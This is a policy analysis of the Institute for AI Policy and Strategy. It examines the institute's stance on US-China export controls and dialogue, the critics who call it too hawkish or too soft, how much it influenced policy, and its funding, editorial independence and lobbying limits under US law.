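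IAPS has also written specifically about China. Its publications include a study of how leading Chinese AI thinkers built their own safety institute and a comparison of how the US and Chinese governments regulate general-purpose AI. The institute also lists a report proposing a US-China dialogue on AI risks and incidents, modeled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Another report it lists is a guide to checking where exported chips have gone.

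IAPS staff have also taken part in such talks. In spring 2026, IAPS researcher Karson Elmgren went to China with Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network to discuss how people might lose control of AI systems. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote that they had made "the American case" and found a basis for structured dialogue between the two countries.

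The March 2025 submission is an awkward exception, because IAPS did not propose dialogue with China in it. Perhaps its staff thought that the new administration would dismiss the idea. But IAPS could have proposed it directly to the White House, and instead asked for tighter controls. Anyone who read only the submission would have thought the institute more hawkish than its other work suggests.

### Whether controls make AI safer

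Many people support export controls because they fear AI rather than China. Training the most capable systems takes enormous numbers of chips, so a government that controls the chips can limit how many organisations can build those systems. Grunewald and Aird described their proposals as possible "building blocks for AI chip nonproliferation more broadly". A lead over China might also give American companies time to test a system properly before releasing it.

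That argument depends on the controls working and on the companies spending the extra time on safety. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that on their own the controls "will largely fail" to slow China, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. The controls also don't require American companies to use their lead for testing. If the companies build faster instead, China has more reason to hurry and less reason to trust American proposals on safety.

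Effective altruists have argued about this among themselves. When Davis's first article appeared, one commenter replied in detail on a forum thread with the same title, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. The commenter rejected his claims that the controls had wrecked supply chains and had already failed, but agreed that CSET had been a major contributor and found the rise in tension "fairly concerning". The commenter wrote that whether CSET had been right to push for the controls "probably depends on one's views on AI x-risk" (existential risk). Another participant was harsher, arguing that if organisations with longtermist roots kept joining an AI arms race, people should judge longtermism by that result.

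Later, a freelance journalist posted *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* on the Effective Altruism Forum. It attacked a US government commission for promoting a militarised race and compared the commission's warnings to the false "missile gap" of the Cold War. So the movement has no single view on China, and a grant from Open Philanthropy does not reliably show what its recipient thinks.

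Technology companies also did much to spread the idea of a race. According to Transformer's 2026 article, Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would let China take the lead. Nvidia argued against export controls by saying that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Competitive language is therefore weak evidence that a speaker favours a particular policy towards China, since people who want to sell chips there use it too.

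The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which would benefit if the blame moved to the companies. But the article also names CSET and RAND among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, so it adds companies to Davis's account without absolving the network.

### The opposite charge

In 2025 James Erwin, a conservative who works on innovation policy at Americans for Tax Reform, accused the same movement of being soft on China. His *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* compared effective altruists to hippies who wanted America to destroy its own nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Erwin argued that licences, safety rules and international agreements would restrict American companies while Chinese companies went ahead with state money.

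Erwin names no effective altruist who wants China to win. His argument is about what their rules would do, and he leaves out the chip controls that Davis blames on the same movement. Those controls are strong evidence against his headline, since a movement that wanted China to win would be unlikely to help cut off China's chip supply.

The two critics nevertheless disagree less than they seem to. Davis objects to the controls on China, while Erwin objects to the rules for American companies. Someone who fears powerful AI in general may well want both to keep advanced chips from China and to have American companies test their models.

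Erwin doesn't name IAPS, and his charge fits it badly. In the 2025 submission, IAPS asked for wider chip controls and better protection of American AI from foreign spies. Its proposals on testing relied mainly on standards, guidance and voluntary cooperation, and it did not ask for a licensing system for AI models. A reader who shares Erwin's worries might still object to IAPS's interest in talks with Beijing, but IAPS has proposed them alongside tighter enforcement.

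### Whether IAPS changed policy

IAPS's publications are good evidence of what it wants governments to do, but they leave out its private briefings and are poor evidence of whether any government listened.

The H20 chip shows why it is hard to credit IAPS with changes in export policy. IAPS asked for controls on the chip in March 2025, and the government restricted it in April. But in August the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again in return for 15% of the revenue. If IAPS's influence explains the April decision, it is unclear why that influence vanished within four months. The president's trade negotiations and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, probably mattered more than any think tank.

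The same problem arises with chip tracking. IAPS published research on verifying the location of AI chips in April 2024, and by April 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies confirm that their chips are where they should be. The bill is similar enough to the research that IAPS may have contributed. But CNAS had also published on the subject, and press reports of smuggling had given lawmakers other reasons to act.

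About two weeks after Elmgren's trip, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called the decision significant. AI was already on the summit's agenda, so the timing is weak evidence that the trip had any effect.

The evidence about CSET is different because its former staff held the relevant government jobs, and officials who worked on the policy described their part in it to reporters. No official is known to have said anything similar about IAPS.

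## How IAPS has answered critics and described its independence

Neither IAPS nor its leaders are known to have replied directly to the 2023 and 2024 coverage of the network. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the institute, has since defended export controls, but to other effective altruists. In a 2026 forum comment that is apparently his, he argues that China would agree to a mutual pause in AI development only if the alternative were a race it was losing, so America should keep its advantage in chips until there is a deal. This is a coherent answer to the charge of hawkishness, but it works only if Washington wants a pause. He may also have been working for a different employer by then. *Peter Wildeford*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which seeks bipartisan support for AI legislation.

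On undue influence, the institute's public answer consists of its standing statements about money and independence.

### The launch pledge and the governance page

In its launch text, IAPS called itself nonpartisan and said it did not accept money from for-profit organisations. It also acknowledged that some of its work was not public. It named no donors and referred readers to a separate funding policy.

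That policy has two versions. In one, IAPS repeats the ban on for-profit money and adds a broader ban on "funding that we believe might compromise our intellectual independence". It says that nonprofit philanthropic organisations and individuals fund all of its work. This version identifies Rethink Priorities as the institute's sponsor but does not mention that Open Philanthropy is its largest known funder.

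The other version, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, names Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, "allied government" and individuals as donors. (The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for work on long-term risks, much of it from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.) This version also says that "editorial control rests with our team" and that staff set the research agenda and choose their methods. IAPS adds that it does not lobby for donors. The available passages do not repeat the ban on for-profit money.

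IAPS may have dropped the ban, but the dates leave this unclear. Longterm Wiki's automated checks found the version with named donors on 31 March 2026 and again on 30 April. A saved copy of the version with the ban is dated 16 April, between those checks. IAPS could have removed its donors' names and restored them within a month, but that seems unlikely. The copy's date is probably when someone stored it, and the April check may also have used a saved page.

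The wording is a better guide to which version came first. The version with the ban is probably older, because it resembles the launch text and says that IAPS's money comes "solely" from philanthropic organisations and individuals, which would be false if a government had already funded IAPS. IAPS probably wrote the version with named donors before late 2025, because it uses the name Open Philanthropy, which the funder dropped at that time.

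If so, IAPS became more open about its donors, but there is no evidence that it also began to accept corporate money. In March 2025, IAPS (2025) told the White House that it refused funding that "could compromise the integrity of its research". This promise is looser than a ban on corporate money, since IAPS decides which funding it covers, but a general promise in a short description doesn't cancel a specific one made elsewhere. The ban was policy at the launch, but whether it still is remains unconfirmed.

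"Allied government" is the least satisfactory entry in IAPS's donor list. It presumably means a foreign government friendly to the United States, but IAPS does not say which one, how much it gave or what the money was for. An institute that advises Washington on national security has more reason to explain a gift from a foreign government than one from a private citizen.

### Whether editorial control works in practice

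Outsiders can't see how IAPS edits its papers, so the best evidence of how its researchers dealt with funders comes from Rethink Priorities, which IAPS was still part of in 2023.

Late that year a prospective donor asked whether the charity relied so heavily on Open Philanthropy that its researchers could not speak freely. Wildeford, then the charity's co-chief executive, evidently wrote the reply in the forum thread *Can you assure me that Rethink’s researchers are independent?*. It said that no client had an editorial veto, and that the charity had always refused clients who only wanted their existing beliefs confirmed. The largest client, presumably Open Philanthropy, provided about 47% of the charity's income in 2023. The reply said that "some version of RP would still survive" if that client left.

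The reply also said that its writer knew of no case in which the charity had wanted to publish something that an institutional client wanted withheld. The clients may have been tolerant, but as far as the writer knew, the promise had never been tested in a dispute.

A former researcher on wild animal welfare described a different kind of dispute, which began when Open Philanthropy asked for his opinion of a grant. He recommended the grant but added that he did not think effective altruists should fund many researchers in the field. He said someone at the charity where he worked told him this was unacceptable because Open Philanthropy was a main funder of its work on wild animals, and gave it as one reason for asking him to resign. He later qualified this account, saying that he had already said he would leave in three months and that he thought he left earlier mainly because a colleague no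 longer wanted to work with him.

Marcus Davis, the charity's chief executive, denied in *All of Marcus_A_Davis's Comments + Replies* that the email was a reason at all. But he confirmed that the charity had a policy on such messages. Before a researcher told a major funder something implying that it should cut or end its support for a department, the leadership expected to know about the message and roughly what it said. Davis said the charity did not want funders to mistake one employee's view for its own.

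The former researcher replied that nobody would have objected if he had praised the field. He argued that only unwelcome opinions had to go through managers, so some researchers would keep quiet to avoid the trouble. Oliver Habryka, who runs another nonprofit and sometimes makes grants, called the policy "a very substantial tax on sharing information with funders". The charity's side answered that an organisation of about 70 people needs rules that a seven-person organisation does not.

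The exchange reflects better on the charity than the original complaint does. The charity let the researcher write up his doubts about the field during paid hours, but would not publish the articles under its name. He said such conflicts were rare. A former member of its global health team said they had never felt pushed toward a particular answer.

None of this involved AI, and no IAPS employee is known to have complained of anything similar. Still, the policy presumably covered IAPS staff while they worked for the charity. It also shows how dependence on a funder can affect researchers even when the funder isn't seeking influence. Open Philanthropy wanted a frank opinion, but the charity's concern for its income made it harder to give one. A promise that staff control their publications does not cover what they say to funders in private.

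Separating from Rethink Priorities would free IAPS from that policy but would not reduce its need for Open Philanthropy's money. Marcus Davis said both organisations expected to achieve more apart, partly because they needed different operational support. Independence was not the main reason for the separation.

### What the law says about lobbying

IAPS's promise not to lobby for donors adds less than it seems to, because US tax law already limits lobbying by charities. A charity that receives tax-deductible gifts may lobby only if lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities, and it may not support or oppose candidates for office.

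Because that phrase is vague, most charities can choose a spending limit instead. The limit on lobbying is 20% of the first $500,000 of a charity's yearly charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. For a budget of $10 million, about what IAPS planned for 2026, the limit would be $650,000. No more than a quarter of that could be spent on urging the public to contact legislators. As long as IAPS is legally part of Rethink Priorities, any such limit applies to the charity as a whole.

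The tax definition of lobbying is also narrow. It mainly covers telling legislators or their staff what to do about specific legislation, or urging the public to do so. It usually excludes research that presents the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves, even if the research ends with a recommendation. It also excludes most attempts to persuade the executive branch about regulations. IAPS was therefore probably not lobbying under tax law when it asked the White House to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. A private briefing at the Commerce Department on the same subject probably wouldn't count either. Asking Congress to give the export control bureau more money might count.

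The Lobbying Disclosure Act, which is separate from tax law, covers contacts with senior executive officials. But an organisation generally has to register only if an employee spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying and its lobbying costs exceed about $16,000 a quarter. A think tank can brief many officials without reaching either threshold.

Good Ventures, which makes most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, is a private foundation and faces a stricter rule. It must pay a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying. It can still give general support to a charity that lobbies, and the charity can decide to spend some of that money on lobbying. The law therefore discourages a foundation from hiring IAPS to push a bill, but neither the law nor the institute's promise prevents IAPS from lobbying for its own views, which may be the same as its donor's.

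IAPS seems to want to persuade people as well as study policy. Its job advert *Institutional Resilience Researcher* says the institute is open to exceptional candidates who would prefer "a more advocacy-shaped role". Advocacy is legal for a charity, and much of it is not lobbying, but the phrase fits a little awkwardly with the institute's description of itself as a source of research.

### How well the safeguards answer the charges

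IAPS has offered four safeguards against undue influence, and critics have made four charges that they might answer.

| Charge | No corporate money | Named donors | Editorial control | No lobbying for donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies have captured the institute | Stops direct payments | Lets readers look up donors' investments | Helps if a donor has a commercial interest | Stops a donor from buying support for a bill |
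| It relies on one funder | No help | Identifies the funder but not its share | Weak if losing the grant would cost jobs | No help |
| Its staff share the funder's outlook | No help | Gives readers a clue | No help | No help |
| Its influence is hidden | No help | Strong, if the list is complete | Outsiders can't check it | Leaves private briefings untouched |

The ban on corporate money, if it still holds, is a good answer to the simplest form of industry capture, in which a company pays for a paper that suits its interests. But the ban doesn't cover donors' own financial ties to the industry, and some of the institute's donors made money from AI companies. Tallinn led the 2021 funding round in Anthropic that Moskovitz joined. Stan reported that the next wave of AI safety philanthropy, estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies listing their shares.

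IAPS asked for tighter limits on chip sales, which would cost Nvidia money, so it is hard to describe the institute as captured by the AI industry in general. But Anthropic also supports export controls, so this position doesn't show whether the institute is independent of Anthropic's investors.

A list of donors' names can mislead readers about how much IAPS depends on each one. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a 2025 grant of $572,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including a matching pledge of $300,000. That total is about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy's current grant provides in an average year. In late 2023, Rethink Priorities sought $114,000 from smaller donors to train one more AI policy researcher, partly to protect the think tank's independence.

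Tax law may eventually put more pressure on IAPS to broaden its funding than its own policy does. A charity of this kind normally must get at least a third of its support from the public over five years, or the tax authorities will treat it as a private foundation. Most of a very large gift from a single foundation doesn't count towards that third. A charity can pass with as little as 10% if it has other signs of public support, and a new one has five years before the test applies. An independent IAPS would therefore have a legal reason to find more donors, and some time to do so.

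The safeguards are least effective against a shared outlook. IAPS recruits through effective altruism's *Opportunities Board*, where it advertised a special projects job in 2026. In 2023 Rethink Priorities counted IAPS staff among about 40 people it employed or supported to reduce existential risk from AI, and estimated that this group made up 3% to 10% of people doing such work worldwide. This is not improper, since most think tanks attract staff who agree with their mission. But editorial control does little to answer critics who object to which views get funded.

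### Evidence from outside the institute

An organisation's description of itself is good evidence of what it has promised, and people can hold it to that later. But the description does little to show that the organisation has kept its promises, especially when some of its work is private.

Financial records would do the most to address the charge of dependence. FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, offers its tax returns and its application for tax-exempt status on a page called *We are committed to transparency*. FAR.AI gives readers more to check than IAPS does, even though it does paid work for AI companies, which IAPS's launch pledge appears to rule out. The law does not require public charities to reveal their donors' names, so IAPS would have to publish each large donor's share voluntarily.

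Open Philanthropy's public page for its first grant to IAPS mentions no conditions on content, but the page is a short summary. The full grant agreement would be much stronger evidence of whether Open Philanthropy had attached any conditions.

The most persuasive evidence of independence would be research that went against the funder's views. Rethink Priorities comes close with its work on comparing the welfare of different species and choosing between charitable causes. Marcus Davis said that, as far as he knew, Open Philanthropy had not adopted the approach the charity recommended on any of its major projects in this area, although it had paid for part of the work. IAPS has no well-known equivalent. A paper concluding that chip controls were not worth their cost, or that Open Philanthropy had overestimated a catastrophic risk, would do more for IAPS's reputation for independence than another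 statement on its governance page.
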